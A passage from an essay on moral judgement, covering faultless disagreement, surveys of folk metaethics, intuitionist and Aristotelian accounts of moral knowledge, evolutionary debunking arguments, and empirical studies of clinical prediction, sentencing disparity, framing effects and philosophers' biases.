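Imprecise comparability would not make Ruth and Adam's disagreement faultless when the wait is between two hours and five. Promises and pain may be only imprecisely comparable, as Parfit thought many goods are, so that neither outweighs the other. In that case you may drive either your friend or your neighbour, so Ruth is mistaken in saying that you ought to drive your friend, and Adam is mistaken in saying that you ought to drive your neighbour. For the disagreement to be faultless, both would have to be right. Ruth cannot easily believe that Adam is right, because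 if she thinks he is not mistaken in believing that you ought to leave your friend behind, she has little ground for insisting that you ought not to.

### How people classify moral claims

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what ordinary people mean, and psychologists have tried to find out what that is. In the best-known study, *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008), Goodwin and Darley gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and marked it as true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenters then picked five statements, two of them ethical, on which the student had a strong view, and told the student that somebody else disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither was mistaken, or that the student's own view might be mistaken.

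A response scored 3 if the student treated the statement as true or false and thought one party was mistaken, 2 if she did only one of these, and 1 if she did neither. In a second experiment, with 71 undergraduates and five theology students, the first question was whether there could be a correct answer.

| Kind of statement | Example | Average score, first experiment | Average score, second experiment |
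|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Boston is further north than Los Angeles | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Convention | Wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 1.34 | 1.43 |

On these figures, the students treated ethics much more like fact than like taste. But the scores cover only statements they felt strongly about. When the students in the first experiment classified the whole list, they chose "true" for 61 per cent of their answers about the bank robbery, but only 8 per cent about assisted death and 2 per cent about abortion. Only 13 of the 50 put all the ethical statements in the same category. Students who based their morality on God scored higher than the others.

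The question about disagreement is an imperfect measure. A student who believes there is a right answer about abortion, but is unsure what it is, will hesitate to call the other person "surely mistaken". Some students may suppose that the other person had a different situation in mind. Goodwin and Darley asked about this and discarded seven of 102 responses in their first experiment. In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* (2014), Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo compared the measure with a rival one and noted that answers change with the moral claim, the method, and how similar the two people who disagree are.

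In 2011, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues had shown the effect of similarity. Participants read about someone who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. When a fellow student and another person from the same culture disagreed about whether this was wrong, most participants said that one of them must be mistaken. Fewer said so if the other person belonged to an isolated warrior tribe, and fewer still if he was an alien who cared only about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe. Sarkissian, in *Aspects of Folk Morality*, concluded that ordinary views about morality are "woolier" than most philosophers had assumed. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes another study, in which people who were more open to new experience were more likely to say that neither party had to be wrong.

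But participants may have excused the alien because he could not understand what harm is. In *Folk moral objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) varied whether the alien could understand the harmful act, made other changes to the design, and found that participants gave objectivist answers at high rates. On this evidence, some of the apparent relativism came from how the experimenters had set up the question.

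Even a perfect survey would not settle whether there are moral truths, since people could believe in them and be mistaken, as Mackie thought they were. But survey results do bear on Ayer's view, because he said he was describing the conventions of our actual language. Many of the Princeton students evidently took themselves to be saying something true about bank robbery. They were much less willing to claim truth for their views on abortion and assisted death, where considerations conflict as they do for Ruth and Adam. This fits Ross's view that we have only opinions about such conflicts. But people also disagree more about these questions, and Beebe reports a later finding by Goodwin and Darley that people treat a moral claim as more objective when they think most others accept it. The students may have been responding to the lack of consensus rather than the conflict of reasons.

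## What kind of ability judgement would have to be

Many of the Princeton students thought it was simply true that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad. If they knew this, they seem to have needed more than logic and observation to know it. Philosophers have described the ability behind such judgements in three main ways.

| Account | What the ability takes in | What it does | How it could go wrong |
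|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | A claim, such as "One ought to return a kindness" | Enables a person to see that the claim is true, without proof | She mistakes a strong feeling or a custom for insight |
| Trained perception | A particular person or situation | Picks out what matters there | Inexperience, self-interest or bad character hides what matters |
| Ordinary use of concepts | The facts of a real or imagined case | Classifies the case under a concept the person already has | She imagines the case badly or misapplies the concept |

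### Intuition and self-evidence

Someone has an intuition when a claim seems true to her on reflection and she has not inferred it from other claims. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard argued that our knowledge of duty starts from such intuitions and needs nothing else. People who find their duties irksome ask why they should do them, and moral philosophers try to answer. Some reply that doing one's duty leads to happiness, but Prichard thought this could only make a person want to do his duty, not convince him that he ought to. Others reply that dutiful acts produce something good. But Prichard thought that when we ask ourselves whether we ought to pay a debt because the money will bring the creditor comfort, we answer at once that this is not the reason.

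Prichard himself thought that we need only the relevant facts to see our duty. You may not realise that you ought to give someone a present until you remember that he once did you a kindness. Remembering it is ordinary thinking, but you then see that you ought to return the kindness as directly as you see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Anyone who still doubts a duty can only put himself in the situation that gives rise to it, or imagine it vividly, and look again. Ruth did what Prichard recommends when she came home and found the neighbour grey with pain, but this did not settle whether she had learned something or was merely upset. Prichard recognised that duties conflict and said we must then ask which obligation is greater, but he offered no method for answering.

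Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, limited this direct insight to general principles, such as that keeping a promise tends to make an act right. He thought people come to see such principles with "mental maturity". He compared this to a child who finds that two matches and two more make four, finds the same with balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two must make four. Ross argued that since we trust our reason in mathematics, we have no ground for distrusting it in ethics.

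Ross gave two reasons why a verdict on a particular act is never certain. The act will probably affect many people in ways we know nothing about, so we can't list everything that counts for or against it. Even with a full list, we couldn't deduce the verdict, just as we can't deduce how beautiful a poem is from its particular merits and defects. So his intuitions give Ruth and Adam only the two considerations they already share.

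Robert Audi, the best-known recent defender of this tradition, defines a self-evident truth as one that a person is justified in believing if she adequately understands it, and that she knows if she believes it on that basis. His definition allows for dissent, because understanding a claim can justify belief without compelling it. *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification* (Audi 2018) adds that adequate understanding takes more than knowing what the words mean. *Toward a Theory of the A Priori* lists further requirements, such as recognising the cases a claim applies to, rejecting sentences that only seem to say the same thing as the claim, and being ready to meet objections.

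Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, objects that understanding a claim is no evidence that it is true, unless the claim is true by meaning. If you ask someone why she believes that promises create obligations, "Because I understand it" is a very odd answer. He thinks intuitions justify beliefs and so are not themselves beliefs. A claim can still seem true to people who know it is false. For example, it seems to him that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, although he accepts that there are not. It also seems to him that if you are permitted to do something, it is wrong for others to try to stop you. He rejects this too, because a striker may try to score and the defenders do nothing wrong by trying to stop him.

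These examples fit the idea that an intuition resembles a visual appearance, which can persist after we discover that it is an illusion. But we discover illusions about lengths with a ruler, and about numbers with a proof. The football example shows that we can also correct a moral principle by thinking of a case. In that example the verdict on the case was clearer than the principle, whereas Ruth and Adam each find their own verdict clearer than any objection the other can raise.

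### Sidgwick's four tests

In *Methods of Ethics*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed four tests for claims that seem self-evident, some sixty years before Ayer complained that nobody could decide between conflicting intuitions. He thought such a claim reaches the highest available certainty only if it passes all four.

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
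3. It is consistent with the other claims one takes to be self-evident.
4. Other people who consider it do not deny it.

Sidgwick thought that reflection is most needed in ethics, because any strong feeling can look like an intuition, and we tend to call whatever we desire desirable. Custom can mislead us in the same way. People often see what is polite at a glance, as clearly as they see what is right, and only later admit that politeness depends on what their society expects. Wellington's sense that Winchilsea owed him a fight or an apology may have been of this kind.

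Sidgwick's reason for the fourth test is that if two people contradict each other, at least one is mistaken. If I have no more reason to suspect the other person's mind than my own, I should be neutral between us for now. He found that the moral rules most people accept, taken as a group, fail his tests. Nearly everyone agrees with the rules while they are vague, but the agreement disappears when somebody makes them precise. Ruth and Adam would both accept "Keep your promises unless something more serious comes up", but only Ruth would accept "Keep your promises unless someone would otherwise be in severe pain for five hours". She could keep the second rule if she had a separate reason to distrust Adam's verdict, such as his being the neighbour's brother.

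The intuitionists failed the fourth test because they disagreed with each other. Hurka's *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing* reports that Moore called it self-evident that right acts always produce the most good, which Prichard and Ross denied. Sidgwick and Moore put most trust in abstract principles, and their successors E. F. Carritt and A. C. Ewing in verdicts on particular cases. Hurka defends the group against the charge of dogmatism, since nearly all of them stressed that intuitions can be wrong and that other people's dissent should lower one's confidence. This makes their position more reasonable, but it also makes intuition harder to compare with seeing that a triangle has three angles. The fourth test is itself open to question, since it fails its own requirement of agreement when philosophers disagree about how far dissent should move us.

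### The eye that comes with experience

Aristotle observed that young people can become good mathematicians, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. He explained that mathematics deals with abstractions, which a clever boy can grasp, while practical wisdom also deals with particular things, which become familiar only over time. The young can repeat general truths about life without being convinced of them. Aristotle compared grasping a particular case to perceiving that the figure in front of us is a triangle. He advised listening to older and wiser people even when they can't prove what they say, because experience has "given them an eye".

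The contrast with mathematics is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that older people know more facts, such as how long a broken wrist hurts and how employers treat applicants who don't turn up. Ruth and Adam already agree on such facts, so experience can help them only if it does more than teach them more facts.

Aristotle thought that judgement takes good character as well as experience. Pleasure and pain distort our beliefs about what to do, though not our beliefs about the angles of a triangle, and wickedness gives us false beliefs about the aims we should start from. He distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which finds the means to any aim, good or bad. So selfishness can keep a person from seeing what matters, however long she has lived. If only a good person sees correctly what is good, people who lack good judgement are badly placed to tell who has it.

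The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch described how a person's view of someone might improve without any new fact or change in conduct. In an example from *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), a mother-in-law, M, behaves perfectly towards her son's wife, D, but privately thinks her vulgar and juvenile. M admits to herself that she is snobbish and probably jealous, and decides to look again. She comes to find D simple instead of vulgar, and delightfully youthful instead of juvenile (Philosophy Break, *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law*). Murdoch called this way of looking "a just and loving gaze", and took the word "attention" from the French philosopher Simone Weil. *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought* interprets goodness in Murdoch as the ability to see people undistorted by how one fears, expects or would like them to be. The Stanford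 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* names McDowell and Putnam among the philosophers who later drew on her.

M might also be deceiving herself, perhaps to keep the peace with her son. Murdoch granted that some people would say so, and replied that she was imagining a case in which M is moved by love or justice. She can stipulate that in an example, but a real person in M's position has to find out which case she is in. She can look for signs of her own jealousy, which are facts about herself. The choice between "spontaneous" and "undignified" is harder to check, because both words may fit the same behaviour.

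Murdoch's example is about seeing a person, but Aristotle's wise man also has to decide what to do. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that deciding is more than finding the means to an end. Someone who takes a drug to relieve pain knows what she wants before she finds the drug. But something can also contribute to an end by being part of it. Someone who wants to be a good friend has to work out what that would involve, and Wiggins thinks that practical wisdom includes specifying the end in this way. Suppose you want to treat both your friend and your neighbour decently. Ruth and Adam can be seen as offering rival accounts of what decency involves that morning. Either account could go wrong by leaving something out or by resting on a poor idea of a good life, as Aristotle thought a self-indulgent man's choices do.

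Jacobs (2023) stresses that, on a view like McDowell's, virtue involves rational considerations as well as a certain sensibility. A person has to know what unkindness is to see that a remark was unkind. But every competent adult knows what unkindness is, which suggests that nobody needs a special ability to see that a remark was unkind.

### No special faculty

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson defended this idea for philosophy in general in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). Suppose a man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. He has good reason to believe that it is noon, and he is right, but most people who hear the story say that he does not know it. Philosophers often call this verdict an intuition. Williamson thinks calling it that explains nothing, because reaching the verdict takes only two everyday abilities. One is working out what would be true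 in an imagined situation. If a rock rolls down a hill and lodges in a bush, we can often tell that it would have reached the lake below if the bush had not been there. The other is telling whether somebody knows something, as we do when we choose whom to ask for directions.

Williamson was writing mainly about knowledge, but his account extends easily to ethics. A reader who judges that you may unplug the violinist imagines waking up in the hospital and applies the word "may", which she has used since childhood. She could go wrong by imagining the situation carelessly or by misapplying the word. Williamson argues that competent speakers can reject even "Every vixen is a female fox." One of his characters rejects it because he thinks that "every" implies that there are some vixens, and he believes that there are no foxes. He uses the words normally otherwise, so it would be strange to say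 that he does not understand them. By the same reasoning, Ruth and Adam can both be fully competent with "ought" and still disagree.

Using a word competently does not show that the word applies to anything. Many people in seventeenth-century Europe used the word "witch" competently and agreed about whom to call one, but there were no witches. Mackie could say the same about "wrong". Williamson can answer that people found out by ordinary means that nobody has a witch's powers, and that nobody has made a comparable discovery about wrongness. This answer puts the burden of proof on Mackie, but it does not help with the disputed cases, where competent speakers disagree.

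### Faculties and sleeping drugs

In section 11 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche mocked Kant's pride in discovering new faculties in human beings. Kant had asked how we can make judgements that go beyond the meanings of words and yet do not rest on experience. According to Nietzsche, Kant's answer amounted to saying that we have a faculty for making them. Nietzsche compared it to the answer of the doctor in Molière's play, who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

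The joke works against anyone whose whole explanation of how Ruth knows what to do is that she has judgement. It is unfair to Kant, who argued at length about how the mind must work for experience to be possible. Naming a power can also be a useful start. Opium did send patients to sleep, and in the early nineteenth century the pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine from it. A theory of judgement has to make similar progress by describing what the ability responds to and what makes it fail. Aristotle and Murdoch do some of this when they describe how selfishness and jealousy distort a person's view. Prichard does less, since he says little about how we see an obligation. The joke hardly affects Williamson, because he adds no faculty to those we already know we have.

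Nietzsche also suggested replacing Kant's question with why we need to believe such judgements. He answered that creatures like us may need to believe them to survive, even if they are false.

### Mackie and the comparison with mathematics

Mackie argued that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe. They would have to prescribe actions to people regardless of what those people wanted. We could be aware of them only through a faculty of moral perception or intuition quite different from our ordinary ways of knowing. He thought that the senses and inference, alone or combined, do not explain how anyone could just see that an act is wrong, as some people claim to.

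Mackie himself named the best reply, which goes back to the eighteenth-century Welsh philosopher Richard Price. Our senses do not explain how we know about number, necessity or the validity of an inference either. Nobody learns by looking that there is no largest prime number, and Achilles could not derive every step of his argument from a further premise. On this view, if that is no objection to mathematics and logic, it is no objection to ethics either. Mackie answered that he hoped philosophers could explain mathematical knowledge without any strange faculty, and that whatever resisted such an explanation should be rejected along with objective values.

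The comparison refutes the general principle that we know nothing except through the senses and what follows from them, but critics doubt that it does more. Mathematicians can usually settle disagreements about a theorem by proof, and physicists rely on mathematics to make predictions that they then check. Ethics has neither advantage in a case like Ruth and Adam's. In an essay in *Methods in Ethics* (2015), an Aristotelian Society collection, Justin Clarke-Doane concludes that philosophers of mathematics have no devices that could rescue ethics from such worries.

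In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Clarke-Doane identifies a deeper difference between mathematics and ethics. Euclidean geometry has exactly one line parallel to a given line through a point not on it, and hyperbolic geometry has many. Mathematicians need not choose between them, because each geometry is true of its own kind of space. If we treated ethics the same way, we would say that Ruth is right about what you ought to do in one sense of "ought", and Adam in another. But you would still have one car and two people waiting, and would have to decide which "ought" to follow.

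The parallel with logic is closer in one respect, because accepting any argument, including Mackie's, requires thinking that there are reasons to believe things. Terence Cuneo argued in *The Normative Web* (2007) that these reasons are as strange as moral ones, so someone who rejects moral facts because they are strange must also give up reasons for belief. Mackie's defenders reply that an argument can be sound even if there are no such reasons, or that reasons for belief depend on a person's wish to have true beliefs. The first reply is consistent, but a person who accepts it can't tell anyone that they ought to be convinced.

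### Street's dilemma and Enoch's reply

Nietzsche's suggestion that we might need our judgements even if they are false has a modern version. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think that their children's survival matters and that someone who has helped them deserves help in return. Creatures who saw a kindness as a reason to injure whoever did it would have left fewer descendants.

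Street argues against realists, who believe that moral truths hold independently of what anyone values. Realists must say whether natural selection had any connection with these truths.

- If it had none, our moral beliefs would match them only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course.
- If our ancestors survived because they perceived moral truths, the realist is offering a scientific explanation, and Street thinks there is a better one. Valuing one's children made people look after them, which would have helped the children to survive whether or not the belief was true.

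Street argues that reflection cannot correct for evolution's influence on our values, because we can only assess some values by means of others, and evolution has influenced those too. Singer had used evolution to discredit one class of verdicts while relying on another, but Street's argument applies to both. Sidgwick's tests do not help, since everybody might share a clear and consistent belief simply because everybody descends from the same kind of ancestor. Street concluded that value depends on what creatures like us value, in which case it is no surprise that we know something about it.

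The Israeli philosopher David Enoch defended realism in a 2010 paper and in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He accepts that moral truths did not cause our moral beliefs and that our beliefs did not create the truths. Two things can match without either causing the other if a third thing explains both, as when one person sets two clocks to the same time. Enoch gives an explanation of this kind for moral beliefs and truths, in four steps.

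1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards values that helped them to survive.
3. Since survival is good, values that led people towards it also tended to lead them towards something good.
4. So our moral beliefs started out near enough to the truth for reflection to improve them.

One objection to Enoch is that he starts from a moral belief, although Street asked why we should trust any moral beliefs. His defenders reply that we have the same problem with the senses, since biologists explain why our eyes are reliable using facts about light and objects that people discovered by looking. But biologists could have found that our eyes mislead us, as they have with some illusions. It is less clear that an explanation like Enoch's could have shown our moral beliefs to be unreliable. Darwin remarked that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women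 would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Philosophers among these people could also start from the premise that survival is good, observe that the killings help the hive to survive, and conclude that their moral sense is roughly reliable. Enoch can reply that they would be wrong about the killings, but he would be relying on the values that evolution gave him.

He also concedes that some luck remains, because it is fortunate that natural selection favoured something good. He thinks this is a much smaller coincidence than each of our beliefs separately happening to be true. Even if he is right, his explanation supports only broad beliefs, such as that relieving pain is good and that people should cooperate. Survival is unlikely to have depended on whether someone would break a promise to spare a neighbour two hours of pain or would do so only to spare them five.

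### Knowledge or only skill

The intuitionists' account, if it is right, supports the knowledge claim for general principles, but for conflicts between them it supports only the weaker form that Ross defended. He wrote that we are more likely to do our duty if we reflect on the considerations than if we act on a whim, just as we are more likely to benefit ourselves if we estimate the consequences of our acts. The parallel is imperfect because we can check whether careful planners prospered, but we can't check how often careful thinkers did their duty without first deciding what their duty was.

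Trained perception supports the skill claim even if Street and Mackie are right. Someone who has learned to notice embarrassment, or to discount her own jealousy, does better by standards that most people share, wherever those standards came from. Trained perception supports the knowledge claim only if it also detects what is really there. Wiggins offered a compromise in "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), comparing values with qualities such as being funny. Nothing would be funny if nobody had a sense of humour, but a person can still miss a good joke or laugh at a bad one. On this view, moral knowledge requires no strange faculty and is possible for people who share a sensibility. If two good judges have different sensibilities, as Ruth and Adam do about waits of between two and five hours, it is unclear that either is mistaken.

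Williamson's account supports the knowledge claim in clear cases, provided that "wrong", unlike "witch", applies to something. It supports the skill claim least, because it appeals to a competence that nearly every adult has. Anyone using the account to defend the idea that some people judge better than others would have to add that people differ in how carefully they imagine cases and apply their concepts. That addition is plausible, and psychologists can test it.

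## How judgement performs when it is tested

Psychologists can test judgement in two ways, depending on whether anybody later learns the right answer. If a psychiatrist predicts that a patient will relapse within a year, a researcher can wait a year and check. If a magistrate sends a thief to prison for eighteen months, no later event reveals whether that was the right sentence. A researcher can still test for consistency by giving the same case to other magistrates, or to the same magistrate again in different words. If there is only one right answer, conflicting verdicts prove that somebody has made a mistake, but matching verdicts may all be wrong.

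### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting what people would do, such as whether a student would pass a course or a prisoner on parole would reoffend. In the "clinical" method, a professional thinks over the information, perhaps with colleagues. In the "mechanical" method, a fixed formula combines the information. The formula did about as well as the professionals or better in all but one study. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* extended the comparison to 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in about half of them, the two methods roughly tied in most of the others, and the professionals were clearly better in eight. In 2000 William Grove and others published a full meta-analysis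 of these studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average.

Later reviews also found formulas more accurate than human judgement, though the margin varies. A review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners found that using a formula improved accuracy by 13 per cent in the most rigorous studies. In medicine the gap can be very small. Across 41 studies of doctors predicting how their patients would fare, the formulas had a median score of 0.73 and the doctors 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reviewers considered nearly all of these studies to be at high risk of bias.

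Statisticians normally use past cases to work out how much weight each piece of information deserves. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), by the American psychologist Robyn Dawes, showed that formulas can beat expert intuition even when they give every item equal weight. In one of its examples, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants for graduate study at the University of Oregon had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the same people. An equally weighted sum of their test scores, their grades and the quality of their previous college had a correlation of 0.48.

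Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's best-known example, a formula that predicts whether a couple are happy by subtracting the number of times they argue from the number of times they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Somebody had to realise that sex and arguments were the things to count, but anyone could then do the subtraction. Dawes thought people are good at picking out what matters and bad at combining it. If he was right, people do badly at the part of judgement that Wellman compared to lifting two objects to see which is heavier.

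Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that Meehl's result depends on there being few possible outcomes, data that a machine can read, and predictions that researchers score only on average. Suppose that 70 of every 100 prisoners with a certain record reoffend. A formula that predicts reoffending for all 100 is right 70 times. A parole board that tries to pick out the 30 exceptions, but has no ability to recognise them, will be right about 49 of the 70 prisoners it expects to reoffend and about 9 of the other 30, or 58 in total. The board can beat the formula only if more than half of the prisoners it picks as exceptions do not reoffend.

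Meehl agreed that there are real exceptions. A formula may predict that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, if clinicians were good at recognising such cases, they would have beaten the formulas more often than they did.

### Why this says little about promises and pain

Statisticians can build a formula for relapse because they have records of who relapsed. There are no records of which promises people ought to have broken, so nobody can use this method to find the right weights for Ruth and Adam's considerations, or to show that equal weights do better than Ruth's or Adam's own judgement.

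Dawes discusses a case in which people used a formula to answer a partly moral question. In the 1970s the police in Denver wanted a more powerful bullet, and some citizens objected. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on how well they would stop an attacker, how badly they would injure him, and how much they would endanger bystanders. The researchers advising the city gave the three ratings equal weight, and the council accepted the bullet that scored best. Tests on a firing range could check the experts' ratings, but someone had to judge which things to rate and whether an attacker's injuries should count as much as the danger to bystanders, because no test could settle either question.

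Meehl's result still bears indirectly on moral questions. Many moral decisions depend on predictions, such as how long the wrist will hurt or whether the friend would get the job, and a formula may well predict these better than Ruth or Adam. The result is also a reason for modesty. The clinicians were experienced and had a right answer to aim at, yet they combined the evidence less accurately than a simple sum did. It would be surprising if people combined considerations much better in ethics, where they never find out that they were wrong.

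### Federal judges and sixteen offenders

In the autumn of 1979 interviewers asked 264 American federal judges, in their offices, to sentence 16 imaginary offenders. Each description gave seven facts, including the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and criminal record, and whether he had pleaded guilty. Judges could choose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) used the answers of 208 of the judges to calculate how much of the variation in sentences came from differences between the cases and how much from differences between the judges.

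| Source of the variation | Whether to imprison | Length of prison term | Length of supervision | Size of fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts of the case | 37% | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Which judge it was | 10% | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Combinations of these | 53% | 34% | 44% | 58% |

The last row includes differences in how much weight judges gave to the same fact. For example, some judges thought bank robbery much worse than fraud and others did not. These differences account for about 23 of the 34 points for prison terms. Together with the 21 points in the row above, they make the choice of judge matter about as much as everything the judges knew about the offender and the crime.

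The differences between the judges' sentences followed a pattern. When the interviewers asked what a sentence was meant to achieve, a majority named the same goal in only four of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give the longest prison terms, and judges who wanted to reform him the shortest. Clancy and colleagues thought that judges already followed their own guidelines, which differed from one judge to the next. Ruth and Adam disagree in much the same way, because each weighs pain and promises consistently but they use different weights.

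These figures also bear on Dancy's claim that a reason can count in opposite directions in different cases. Accomplices who pleaded guilty received 5.6 years on average, compared with 6.7 for those convicted at trial. Main offenders who pleaded guilty received slightly longer terms than those convicted at trial, 8.0 years against 7.6. But such interactions were not very important overall, and the judges mostly seemed to add up the facts without letting one change the meaning of another.

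The judges knew much less about these offenders than they would about real ones, and might have agreed more with fuller information. Clancy and colleagues therefore warned against treating their percentages as measurements of what happens in court. In an earlier exercise by the Federal Judicial Center, judges in and around New York sentenced the same defendants on paper, and their sentences also varied widely. In one extortion case they ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. However, the judges' disagreements over particular issues had no noticeable effect on the amount of disparity in that exercise, so it is uncertain how much disparity comes from consistent differences of principle.

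### What guidelines changed

Congress responded to disparity with a 1984 law that created a sentencing commission. From 1987 the commission's guidelines gave judges a narrow range of prison terms for each combination of offence and criminal record, and limited their power to depart from it. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so over time each judge should receive a similar mix, and researchers can attribute large differences in average sentences to the judges themselves. Economists using this method estimated that the expected gap between two judges in the same court fell from about 17 per cent of the average sentence just before the guidelines to about 11 per cent in the years after.

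In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the federal sentencing guidelines could only be advisory. The economist and lawyer Crystal Yang later found that the differences between judges' sentences roughly doubled after the ruling. TRAC's *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices*, a study of more than 370,000 cases completed between 2007 and 2011, found that judges in the same courthouse could give very different typical sentences for similar cases. Differences between districts seem to matter less, since Hartley and Tillyer found that they accounted for very little of the variation in sentences.

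Rules can therefore make judges more consistent without making their sentences just. A 1986 law, which the guidelines followed, set the same minimum term for five grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. Judges who applied this ratio faithfully agreed with one another, so measuring only the differences between their sentences would not have revealed a problem. Most of the people who received the longer sentences were black. The commission itself came to think the ratio unjustified, and Congress reduced it in 2010.

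### The same person a week later

Clancy and colleagues studied whether judges agreed with each other, but did not check whether a judge would give the same sentence twice. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and others tested whether people would repeat their own judgements, using moral dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. Imperfect Cognitions' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) summarises the results. Participants rated how strongly they thought that someone should or should not act, and rated the same cases again six to eight days later. About half of the ratings changed at least slightly. In 14 per cent of cases, participants gave up a verdict or adopted one they had not held before. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66.

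The researchers tested three explanations for the instability and found no evidence for any of them. Some of it may be measurement error, because a person can choose 5 one week and 6 the next on a seven-point scale without changing her mind, but a revised verdict is harder to dismiss as measurement error. Some participants may have thought the case over and improved their view, but people who change their minds for good reasons should be able to say what they noticed.

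### Saving 200 or losing 400

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme, although the options were the same.

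Psychologists call this a framing effect, and it has been replicated. In 2014 a group of laboratories repeated the experiment with 36 samples of participants and found an effect about half the size of the original. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Journals prefer striking results, so small studies that find little are less likely to be published. After an adjustment for the missing studies, the estimate fell to 0.22. An effect of 0.50 means that about 69 per cent of one group would score above the other group's average. An effect of 0.22 means about 59 per cent would, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

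The evidence is narrower than the number of experiments suggests. Of the 243 estimates that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from variations on it. In all these problems, people choose between a safe option and a gamble. The results do not show that wording would alter anyone's belief that a promise counts for something, or that it would affect Ruth and Adam by a similar amount.

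Researchers also disagree about whether the two wordings mean the same thing. David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the first group has a better safe option than the second, and it is reasonable for the groups to choose differently.

### Philosophers under test

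One reply to these experiments, the *expertise defence*, is that they mostly test people who have never thought hard about such cases. Undergraduates' mistakes with instruments are no reason to reject physics, and moral philosophers may likewise have trained themselves to ignore the wording and order of cases. Williamson, among others, has been optimistic about philosophers' expertise.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this defence in 2012, using trolley problems and two other types of moral case. The order in which people read the cases changed the verdicts of professional philosophers as much as those of other people. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes their second experiment, which gave the philosophers a better chance of avoiding this effect. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had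 graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

Participants first read two cases like the ones Singer discussed. In both, a man can save five people from a runaway boxcar, either by diverting it towards one person (the Switch case) or by pushing a hiker in front of it (the Push case). Some participants read a version with a trapdoor instead of a push. They rated each act from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad. People who read the Switch case first gave switching an average rating of 3.2, and those who read it second gave it 4.2. Among those who read the Switch case first, 24 per cent rated switching and pushing the same, compared with 45 per cent of those who read the Push case first.

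The philosophers were no less affected than the others. Professors specialising in ethics seemed, if anything, more affected. When Switch came first, 26 per cent of them rated the two cases equally, against 56 per cent when the other case came first, but the group was too small to show that they differed from other philosophers. The forced delay did not reduce the effect.

Next, the participants chose between a safe programme and a gamble in versions of Tversky and Kahneman's problem.

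| Wording of the first problem they read | Philosophers who chose the gamble | Others who chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| How many will die | 79% | 83% |
| How many will be saved | 32% | 43% |

Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects did no better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used the results to answer Mandel's suggestion that people read "saved" as "at least this many saved". They argued that people who read it that way in the first problem should also do so in the second, but the wording had less effect there. Experts should also have known that the numbers were exact.

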